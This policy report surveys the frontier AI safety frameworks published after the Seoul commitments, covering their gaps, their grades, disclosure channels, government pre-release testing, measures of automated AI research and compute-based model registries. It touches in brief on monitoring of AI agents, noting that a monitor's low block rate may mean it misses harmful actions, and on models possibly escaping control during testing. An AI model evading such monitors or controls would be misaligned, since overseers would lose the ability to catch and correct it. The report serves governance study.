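| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | Published, December 2025 |
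| IBM | Summary of AI governance practices | Not a severe-risk framework, December 2025 |
| Samsung | On-device AI Safety Framework | Not counted by METR, December 2025 |
| Mistral AI | None | June 2026 |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | None | June 2026 |
| Inflection AI | None | December 2025 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | None | December 2025 |
| MiniMax | None | December 2025 |
| 01.AI | None | December 2025 |

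In a press release at the summit, the UK government stressed that companies from China and the United Arab Emirates were among those promising not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not mitigate. It named Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute. Neither company later published a framework, though G42, the other Emirati signatory, did.

A company that has not published a framework may still have a written one. The Future of Life Institute records that Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which developers of the highest-risk models give a framework to the EU AI Office. Officials may therefore hold a Mistral document that the public has never seen, although the Seoul pledge was to publish frameworks.

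### Frameworks with parts missing

The Seoul text also describes what a framework should contain, so a company can publish one and still fall short. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, concluded that most of the original signatories had not met every part of the promise, in a press release that Journal of Cyber Policy reprinted as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). It named Meta and xAI, which had published frameworks, as well as Mistral, which had not.

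METR checked the twelve frameworks for nine elements. All twelve describe safeguards for deployed models, some form of oversight and a way of updating the framework, and eleven cover the security of the model's parameters. Fewer include the elements that would constrain a company most. Nine set capability thresholds, nine say when or how often the company will run its tests, and seven say that the tests will try to draw out everything the model can do.

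The signatories' main promise, in paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, requires a framework to set conditions for halting both development and deployment. In December 2025, only six of the twenty signatories had frameworks that did so: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for halting deployment, Magic and NVIDIA had conditions only for halting development, and Cohere had neither.

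METR recorded only whether such a condition existed, however weakly worded, and several have since become weaker. Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause in February 2026. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided theirs. That conclusion is harsher on OpenAI than its framework warrants, because the framework still requires a halt at its Critical level, but the reviewers also objected to its clause on rivals' safeguards. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the findings to suggest that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a lasting replacement.

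The basic count of twelve uses a loose definition of a framework. It includes Cohere's, which deals mainly with malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. Cohere explicitly excludes nuclear and radiological risks and AI systems that act or replicate autonomously, because it says the methods for studying these dangers are not mature. This is a reasoned position, and most companies give less justification for the risks they exclude. But the Seoul pledge was about severe risks, and a reader who interpreted "severe" strictly might count eleven frameworks.

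### How graders scored them

The most detailed study of the texts comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded all twelve against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practices in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. Scores for each criterion ranged from 0%, for a framework that never mentioned the subject, to 100%. Discretionary wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a firm promise.

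Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues deliberately set a standard higher than current practice in AI, so low scores were to be expected. They therefore also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing provision from any company's framework on every criterion.

The table lists these scores alongside the number of METR's nine elements in each framework and the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades.

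| Company | Elements present, of nine (METR) | Score (Stelling and colleagues) | Framework grade (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | 9 | 24% | not graded |
| Meta | 9 | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% | not graded |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% | not graded |
| xAI | 6 | 16% | D |
| NVIDIA | 5 | 16% | not graded |
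| Magic | 7 | 11% | not graded |
| Naver | 5 | 10% | not graded |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% | not graded |

The six companies with all nine elements also have the six best scores, although Amazon ties for sixth. But their scores range from 18% to 34%, so a framework can include all nine elements and still have little content under each.

Companies received some of their lowest marks, all below 25%, for defining a risk tolerance, the greatest risk a company is willing to accept. A company could state its tolerance as the highest probability it would accept of a given number of deaths from biological weapons, or of a given amount of economic damage from cyberattacks. Without a stated tolerance, a company sets its limit implicitly through the safeguards it chooses, and outsiders cannot easily tell when it has relaxed that limit.

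Companies scored even lower on finding risks that nobody has yet listed. None scored above 10%, because the frameworks concentrate on fixed categories such as weapons and cyberattack. Most also offered little on loss of control beyond describing open research. This is a serious gap because the frameworks are meant to prepare for abilities that do not yet exist.

Companies could improve most easily in governance. A framework that combined the best existing provisions would score 75% on governance, but the median score was 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored nothing for internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail anything like an executive in charge of risk. Other industries solved these problems long ago, and adopting their solutions requires no advance in AI research. In risk analysis, by contrast, even the best provisions combined would score only 39%, which suggests that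 nobody yet has a good method to copy.

The study discloses two weaknesses. It measured companies against a risk management model that SaferAI itself had proposed, and SaferAI had helped G42 write the framework that came third. The reasoning behind all 780 scores is published, so readers can check how much either weakness affected the results.

The Future of Life Institute asked seven academics and policy specialists to give letter grades, though not all of them graded every subject. The reviewers used no fixed weights, and the institute averaged their grades. The panel credited Anthropic with the most detailed framework, Google DeepMind with a sound scale for security and Meta with strong analysis of how threats might unfold. It faulted the industry for rarely setting quantitative thresholds and for leaving unclear who can stop a release. xAI, for instance, does not name who makes the final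 decision.

These complaints closely match SaferAI's, but the two assessments are not fully independent. SaferAI supplied underlying evidence as well as the indicators for this part of the institute's index, though the institute's panel did its own scoring. The assessments differ slightly over Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead because it set out concrete threat scenarios, while Google DeepMind used more discretionary wording. The institute's panel, which graded newer versions of both frameworks, put Google DeepMind ahead.

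Grades also go out of date quickly. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and the institute assessed version 3.2. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the policy since September 2023, five of them since February 2026. Anthropic ranked first in both assessments even though, between the two, it had dropped its general promise to pause, so a high rank is a poor guide to whether a company would pause.

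A company's grade can also depend on which document is assessed. Anthropic's legal document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, covers harmful manipulation and cyberattack, for which the company's voluntary policy has no thresholds. According to the institute, the framework also quantifies large-scale harm, including more than 50 deaths from one incident or $1 billion in damage. Stelling and colleagues left it out because they considered the voluntary policy more comprehensive.

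### Whether companies follow their frameworks

All these grades are based on what companies write. A developer with careful internal practices but a short document would score badly, while one that promised a great deal and did little would score well. A company could also earn marks for having a capability threshold even if it set the threshold so high that a dangerous model would fall below it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge these problems and say that outsiders cannot tell these cases apart without independent audits.

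The Future of Life Institute sent companies a survey to learn more. It lists the frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as substantially implemented, and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as in progress. Anthropic's entry is based on the company's own answer, and xAI did not return the survey. The institute says it has to assume that official reports are truthful, so its list is better evidence of what companies claim than of what they do.

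The clearest alleged departure involves xAI. Stelling and colleagues point out that the company released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card (also called a system card), although it had promised in its framework to share test results. They report no reply from xAI, which published a card the following month. xAI might argue that it had not finally adopted the promise, because its framework was still a draft. But it had presented that draft in response to the Seoul deadline, which had passed five months earlier.

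The removal of the draft's specific capability thresholds is more troubling. Grok 4's results in cyberattack tests exceeded them, according to evidence that Stelling and colleagues cite from another tracker, AI Lab Watch, and they were absent from the final framework xAI issued in August. This does not prove that xAI removed them because the model had crossed them, but a reader who saw only the final version would find no sign of a problem. METR still counts xAI among the companies with thresholds because the final text contains other kinds of quantitative measures, which xAI says it "may utilize".

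Another concern is that OpenAI, in its answers to the institute's survey, said external testing of a model was completed only after a period of broad use inside the company. This does not show that OpenAI skipped its own tests or broke its framework, since the answer concerns only outside testers. No other company explained how its external tests related to internal use, so the others may do the same or worse without having drawn the same criticism.

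Anthropic's report of late and incomplete tests in 2024 is a rare case of a developer publicly listing its failures to follow its framework. Most of the other complaints are about companies revising their commitments, which the Seoul text permits if they explain why. Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions weakened a commitment without a clear justification. If a company publishes no record of changes, outsiders have to compare old and new versions to find them.

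The small number of alleged breaches is only weak evidence of good conduct, because it is very hard to show that a company has broken a promise to act "as appropriate".

### The Chinese developers

None of the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, had published a framework by December 2025, and Zhipu still had not by June 2026. MiniMax and 01.AI joined only three days before the deadline, which excuses them for missing it but not for failing to publish since. Three signatories from elsewhere, Mistral, Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute, had not published one either.

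DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the best-known Chinese developers, never signed the Seoul commitments, so they broke no promise by not publishing a framework. They and Zhipu did sign a Chinese set of pledges, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, which originated in 2024 with China's AI Industry Alliance and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the country's industry ministry. A Carnegie Endowment article that METR lists among its resources treats them as mirroring the Seoul commitments.

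The passages the Future of Life Institute quotes are more general than that comparison suggests. Companies promise to test the safety and reliability of their models, to run regular penetration tests on their infrastructure, and to strengthen their assessment of how others might abuse AI in "frontier fields". These passages don't specify a level of risk at which a company would stop, and signing has not led any of the three to publish its own framework. One of the institute's reviewers called such commitments generic.

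The institute's panel gave DeepSeek an F and gave Zhipu and Alibaba a D- for their frameworks, with some credit for having dedicated safety teams. The Chinese companies did no worse than Mistral, a European company that also received an F. To make the comparison fairer, the institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation, since a company in China may rely on the state for safety rules that an American company would write itself.

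This only partly explains the missing frameworks. China's national standard for AI risk management covers loss of control and misuse in weapons development, but it is voluntary. Local rules in Shanghai and Shenzhen require assessments of high-risk systems before use, but the institute says they do not apply directly to these three companies. In the summary of its findings, the institute calls leaving the most extreme risks entirely to government guidance "complete passivity".

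Zhipu's position is the hardest to reconcile. It has yet to publish the safety framework it promised in Seoul, but it was the only Chinese company to answer the institute's survey. The institute considers it more open than its Chinese peers, with some meaningful arrangements for handling incidents and for threats from models used internally. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the scientists' Beijing call for registration. In October 2025 he also signed a statement calling for a much more demanding measure than a framework, a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

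At least one Chinese organization has published a framework. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute that develops its own models, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI in July 2025. The laboratory had not signed the Seoul commitments, so its framework does not change the count, but the Chinese signatories could use it as a starting point for their own.

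## What developers disclose about capabilities, and to whom

A safety framework ties a company's safeguards to what its models can do, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company is following it unless they know how capable each model is. Developers disclose capabilities in three ways. They publish a system card with a new model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. They send governments confidential reports, some of which the law now requires. They let government institutes test the models directly.

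| Channel | What goes in | Who checks it | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Test results, known risks and safeguards, without details that would help an attacker | Nobody by default, though outside researchers can look for gaps and repeat some tests on the released model | A public document, usually on release day |
| Confidential report | Fuller results, weaknesses in the safeguards, incidents | Officials, if they have the time and expertise | Questions to the developer, or an order where the law allows one; often nothing public |
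| Access for testing | The model itself, ideally before release and with its safeguards switched off | The institute's own testers | Findings for the developer and the government, sometimes with a public summary |

System cards and confidential reports share the weakness that the developer writes them. It chooses the tests, decides how much effort to put into drawing out the model's capabilities, and words the conclusions. Confidentiality lets the company include more detail but does not make the detail more reliable. An institute that tests the model produces its own evidence, but it usually has limited time and learns little about how the company uses the model internally. Officials therefore need both sources, because the reports help them decide what to test and the test results help them judge how far to trust the reports.

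### What the Seoul text lets companies withhold

Paragraph VII of the commitments announced by the UK and Republic of Korea governments lets companies withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit".

The text lists increased risk and commercial sensitivity together as grounds for secrecy, although only the first is meant to protect the public rather than the company. It is unclear whether the proportionality test applies to both. If it applies only to commercial information, any increase in risk, however small, would justify secrecy. In either case, the company makes the judgment itself, and nobody reviews it.

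The exception excuses companies only "insofar as" publication would do harm, so a company that withholds the details of a test should still publish that it ran the test and what it concluded. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* described the exception more broadly, as meaning that companies need not provide any information in such cases.

Under the same paragraph, companies "should" share the withheld details with trusted actors such as their home governments. "Should" is weaker than the "will" that introduces the numbered promises, and "as appropriate" weakens it further. The text sets no deadline or format for these reports and contains no request that governments act on them.

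Paragraph I provides the basis for testing by institutes. Companies' risk assessments should consider results from outside evaluators, such as independent organisations, home governments and "other bodies their governments deem appropriate". This wording allows an American developer to let a British institute test its models, but it also suggests that the US government may have a say in whether it does. Paragraph VIII has companies explain how outsiders are involved "if at all", so a company could comply by stating that none were.

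### One test result for three audiences

A hypothetical case shows how disclosures could be divided between audiences, which the Seoul text does not spell out. Suppose a developer recruits people with basic training in biology and asks them to plan the production of a dangerous virus. Half use an unreleased model with its safeguards removed, and the other half use only the internet. Experts grade the plans and find that the first group solved far more of the difficult steps, enough to put the model past the threshold in the developer's framework.

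The public should learn that the model crossed the threshold. In the system card, the company should also outline the test, including the number of participants, the comparison group, and the size and uncertainty of the difference, and state which safeguards it then added. With this information, researchers and customers can check whether the company did what its framework requires. The company should leave out the questions, the model's answers and any list of the steps on which the model helped most, since readers don't need them for this check and an attacker could use them as a guide. Attackers can learn even from the headline result which model is worth misusing, so the safeguards should be working before the company publishes it.

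A regulator needs the scores for each step, the reasoning behind the threshold and the results of attempts to get around the safeguards. It also needs to know who can use the model without filters and how well the company protects the model's parameters from theft. This information lets officials judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable and compare companies. They can usually do this without holding the model's dangerous answers, and keeping extra copies of those answers increases the risk of theft.

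A testing institute should receive the model with and without its safeguards, the original tasks, and full transcripts of the developer's test. Its main job is to check whether the developer underestimated the model, for instance because staff wrote poor instructions or gave the model too few tools. An institute with security clearance can also test for knowledge that a private company should not have. It can tell the regulator whether the developer's result holds and tell the developer what to fix. The institute would be even more useful if the developer's test had found no danger, because everyone else would relax if they relied on that finding and it was mistaken.

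Commercial secrecy would justify withholding very little in this case. A company might reasonably protect a training method or a technique for drawing out the model's abilities, but a weapons test result is not a trade secret in any ordinary sense.

### How much companies publish

The most detailed measure of public disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other American universities have compiled since 2023. Foundation models are large models that can underlie many products, so the index covers some companies that are not at the frontier. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 concern the model itself, including its capabilities and risks; and 36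 concern its distribution and use.

| Edition | Companies scored | Mean score | Highest score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers' search of public information |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports by the companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports by seven companies; researchers' own for six |

The drop in transparency scores in 2025 probably overstates how much less companies disclose. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the researchers changed the indicators for the first time and made several harder to satisfy. Much of the rise in 2024 also came from the method, since companies could add new information directly to the reports they submitted.

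Some of the decline is real, however. In 2024 the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed that it had used 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train its model, but it gave no figure in 2025. Training compute, which compute thresholds depend on, is among the subjects companies disclose least about. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report when the researchers contacted them also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

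Developers are more open about capabilities than about data or compute, but what they publish is of little use to outsiders. Wan and colleagues found that most companies publish many test results but say little about their methods, and that only some give outside evaluators access before release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, which matters because a model trained on the test questions can score well from memory.

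Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the ranking. They are the five scored members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one. A smaller group finished above them, led by IBM with 95, and another finished below, with xAI and Midjourney, a maker of image-generating models, tied for last with 14.

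The index is a poor guide to safety, as IBM's score shows. IBM had published more about its model than any other company, but it had not published a safety framework for severe risks. The index also rewards companies for publishing the code and prompts that outsiders need to reproduce their risk tests. This is good practice for a bias test but could be dangerous for a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, so a perfect score is not always desirable. Companies get no credit for what they tell a government in confidence.

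The other regular source is a questionnaire that the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs for the G7 group of large democracies. The OECD launched it in February 2025 to monitor a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 agreed in 2023 through the Hiroshima AI Process. The questions follow the code's 11 actions and cover risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

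Participating companies must answer every question, confirm that their answers are accurate and report again each year. The OECD publishes the reports in full. Its staff check that the company is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that the links work, but the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* states that they do not verify the substance of the answers. The OECD can remove a company from its list for giving false information or acting against its own report. Nobody at the OECD routinely looks for such cases, so removal depends on a journalist, regulator or employee finding them.

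The first round produced 25 reports. Participants included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025). The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) concluded that leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure. It based this conclusion on 20 of the companies' own reports, so it is mainly evidence of what the companies say they do.

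In May 2026 the OECD launched a simpler second version to attract smaller organisations, with different questions for those that build models and those that only use them. More than 50 organisations promised to file. The OECD's list (2026) includes Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. Anthropic, which took part in the first round, is not on the list, and neither are Meta and xAI. Companies can file without having promised to, so their absence does not show that they have withdrawn.

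The questionnaire is useful for comparing how companies describe their risk management. But the OECD publishes everything companies submit in their reports, so companies have no reason to include a sensitive test result.

### Models that only the developer can use

Most public disclosure happens when a company releases a model. System cards usually come out that day, and the transparency index gives credit for publishing test results at the same time as the model. By then, the company may have been using the model internally for weeks or months, with a capability that the public, and perhaps the government, did not know about.

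Anthropic's reports on its deployed models are meant to narrow this gap. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August report that it was using its most capable models extensively for its own research and engineering. Its Claude models wrote a large majority of the code the company merged into its production systems. Anthropic judged that its research was going significantly faster as a result, but not yet twice as fast. That estimate is directly relevant to the company's threshold for automated research, but outsiders cannot check it without seeing how the company works.

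Outside review can expose weaknesses in these reports but often comes late. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assessed Anthropic's February 2026 argument about the dangers of automating AI research. The reviewers objected that it overlooked the possibility of research speeding up substantially before AI could do all of it. Neither the report nor the review applied to Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model that Anthropic had moved on to before the review was finished.

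Public tests also cannot show how much faster a company's research has become. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave the example of CORE-Bench, in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and tries to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the test fifteen months later. This shows that they can do a task researchers do, but Anthropic argued that only evidence from inside AI companies can show the speedup.

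### Two measures of automated research

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published such evidence. OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", a goal Sam Altman had set in October 2025. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, the term means a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Eleven days later, Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

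Anthropic's figure comes from a new index that uses a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, with no human in the loop. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic examined Slack messages and other internal records to see how much of its work was at each level. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

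OpenAI supported its announcement with figures on its staff's use of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. According to OpenAI, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices it charges customers, and the top tenth more than $7,000.

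| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Claude "leads" 26% of AI research and development | The company has an "automated research intern" |
| What it measures | Share of work at a given level of AI independence | Whether a system can do a certain kind of task |
| Supporting evidence | Slack messages and other internal records | Time agents spend running, spending on agents, types of task |
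| What people still do | Give general instructions and supervise | Direct the work and set priorities |

The two headline claims are not comparable because one is a proportion of a company's work and the other is a yes-or-no statement about a system. In its definition, OpenAI does not specify how often the intern must succeed or how much of the company's research it must do. A company could truthfully claim to have such an intern whether the intern led 1% or half of the work.

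OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 does not solve the problem because it measures how long agents run, not what they achieve. A company could report a high ratio even if all its agents worked under close direction and led none of its research. Another company might have a low ratio because its agents finished important tasks quickly.

Even the figures that look most alike do not match. Anthropic said that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August. If they ran around the clock, they would do 90,000 eight-hour days of work every day. Anthropic would need about 29,000 human researchers to match OpenAI's ratio, which is implausibly many. Either Anthropic uses agents far more heavily or the two companies count them differently, and outsiders cannot tell which from these figures.

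OpenAI also disclosed facts that make its claim look more modest. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Agents did little high-level planning. Experiments per researcher had reached a record, but researchers also had much more computing power, so the agents may not account for all of the increase.

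Anthropic's approach is the better basis for a common measure, because other companies could rate their own work on the same scale. OpenAI already uses a framework from Epoch AI to sort its agents' activity into six phases of research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Anthropic has urged its competitors to publish similar measurements, and OpenAI wants a law requiring companies to disclose their progress towards self-improving AI. Such a law would achieve little unless it also defined what companies must count and let outsiders check the count.

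Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic says it will bring in outside evaluators to verify some of its measurements. The evaluators would need to examine the underlying records as well as the totals. For example, the company said that an automated monitor checks all its agents' actions and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August. A rate that low could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses most bad behaviour. Telling which would require an estimate of how many harmful actions got through.

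OpenAI says it will balance openness about its research against protecting security and proprietary information. Security is a weak reason to withhold totals like these, since knowing that AI leads a quarter of a company's research wouldn't help anyone attack the company. Protecting proprietary information is a more plausible reason, because rivals could learn how quickly the company is advancing. But governments need to know this too, and a company that considers the figures too sensitive to publish can still report them to governments in confidence.

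Developers that publish their progress may still not disclose their failures. Fortune reported that, days before OpenAI released its research figures, evidence had emerged of an incident involving its agents that the company had not disclosed.

### Access for government institutes

Government testing is the most direct way to check a developer's claims, and it began voluntarily. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release. The agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). The US institute planned to work with its British counterpart when giving the companies feedback. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, had already tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June.

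The arrangement gave each company two government testers, one outside its home country. A second institute can catch what the first missed. A foreign one may also be more willing to report bad news, since it has less reason to worry about an American company's commercial success.

In September 2026 the Trump administration interrupted the British side of the arrangement. It told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their models until US authorities had judged them secure, according to *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. Anthropic then stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

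News outlets described the US instruction as a request, a ban or a policy requiring White House approval. Anthropic complied, and the difference evidently mattered little to it. A government may not need a formal order to get a company to comply if it can license exports, award contracts or create other difficulties for the company.

Letting a home government examine a model first has a reasonable security rationale, because an unreleased model with strong cyberattack abilities is valuable to thieves and each additional institution with access gives them another target. But the British institute was set up to handle such models, and delaying its work delays the discovery of dangers that US testers might miss. To reduce the risk of theft, the home government could set security conditions for foreign testing without stopping it.

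On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the block. Reuters relayed the story, which The Business Times published as *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, and added that spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded. The next day the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed in a speech that Britain would keep its access to the most powerful models before release. The American decision is still known only from press reports and Narayan's account.

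The British government wants early access partly to protect its own systems. Narayan said two government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, and officials were trying to fix such flaws faster. Testers who see a model before release can tell officials what kinds of attacks to prepare for, while a system card published on release day informs attackers and defenders at the same time.

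When asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan was confident about testing the latest generation of models but would not promise more. He told Bloomberg that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

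## How registration above a compute threshold works

The scientists at the IDAIS meetings asked for registration without describing how a register should work. Most of the detail comes from two other proposals. Three months before the Oxford statement, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023) argued in *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* that governments knew only what companies chose to tell them about large models, and that the first step was to find out who was training them. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, worked out what a developer would file and how a government would enforce registration. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at the University of Toronto who had also advised OpenAI, helped write both proposals, which helps explain why they agree on the main points.

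### Who files, and when

Under both proposals, the developer registers the model with a national government. Hadfield and colleagues suggested that a secure office in the US Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run the American register. McKernon and colleagues wanted officials to outsource little of the work, because doing it would teach them about AI. Businesses that only use a model would not have to register it, but they would have to check that its developer had.

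McKernon and colleagues propose that developers register a model before giving the public access to it, when they know how much compute they used and how the model performed in tests. Requiring registration earlier would create work for models that are never released. They acknowledge that a model could cause harm sooner, for instance if it escaped control during testing or someone stole it, and think governments should eventually examine models during development.

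That concession matters because this register would not list a model while its developer used it only inside the company, so a model that was never released would never appear.

The timing of filing varies. The IDAIS proposal from Beijing covers training runs, which implies some filings before training has finished. EU developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the compute threshold, or of expecting it to, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. China's existing register accepts filings up to ten days after publication.

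A register could also take filings in two steps. Before a large run, the developer would send a short notice with its name, an emergency contact and the planned training compute. It would complete the entry before first using the model, inside or outside the company. McKernon and colleagues worried that early filings would be unreliable, but a developer has to budget for computing power before it starts, so it can at least give its planned compute early.

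Developers release many versions of the same model, and a full entry for each would fill the register with near-duplicates. McKernon and colleagues propose a solution borrowed from American drug regulation, which lets one entry cover several strengths of a medicine. A developer would group similar models into a family and file full details only for the most capable. A new version would need its own full entry if it exceeded that model by about 20% in size, compute, training data or a dangerous ability. A model released more than two years after the family's first registration would start a new family. Developers would also check their entries twice a year.

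### What a filing contains

Hadfield and colleagues asked for information on the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but the company would keep the model itself and its data files. McKernon and colleagues expanded this list and specified what to leave out.

| Subject | What the developer files | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Legal name, address, emergency contact | Client lists, ownership, revenue |
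| Openness | Licence; whether users can get the parameters, data or code | |
| Size | Total and active parameters, with the total accurate to within 10% | |
| Training compute | FLOP for the first training and everything after it, to within 10% | |
| Training data | Number of tokens, to within 5%; types of data, such as text or genetic sequences | Sources and copyright status |
| Design | General type of model, number and kinds of layers | Anything that would let a rival copy it |
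| Hardware | Total speed of the computing clusters; name of any cloud provider | Location of data centres |
| Security | How the company protects the parameters, data and code | |
| Tests | Methods and results of any tests it ran | |
| Monitoring | What it watches for after release and what triggers a response | |

The entry on tests has a weakness, because developers must report the results of any tests they run but don't have to run any. A careless company would therefore have less to report than a careful one. McKernon and colleagues accepted this because they thought the science of testing was too immature for a government to require particular tests. They expected to add requirements as the science improved.

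Almost everything in the register would be confidential, because test results could help attackers and design details could help rivals. The public could only look up whether a particular model was registered.

Officials could use the entries to identify which companies a rule applies to, look for breaches of export controls or biological weapons law, and reach the right person quickly after an accident. They could also compare figures from several companies when drafting new rules.

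The main penalty for not registering would be the loss of customers. Hadfield and colleagues would make it illegal to deploy or use an unregistered model above the threshold, so a phone maker or search company would ask for proof of registration before buying access. McKernon and colleagues compared this to the checks banks must make on their customers. They would also fine developers that failed to register, by the day or as a share of annual turnover. Relying on buyers to check registration spreads enforcement across many businesses, but it has no effect on a developer that sells nothing and uses its model privately.

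### Estimating training compute

A developer can estimate the compute it needs to train a language model with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. To predict each token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes roughly twice as many operations, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token. Rahman (2026) describes this as the standard formula in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

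Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula includes only those active parameters.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model released in 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. All 405 billion of its parameters are active, so its training compute was about 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released at the end of that year, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Rahman cites the same two totals from the developers' reports. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP covers only Llama 3.1 405B, and a threshold of 10²⁶ covers neither model.

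DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives the figures for two newer models.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Just below | No |
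| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

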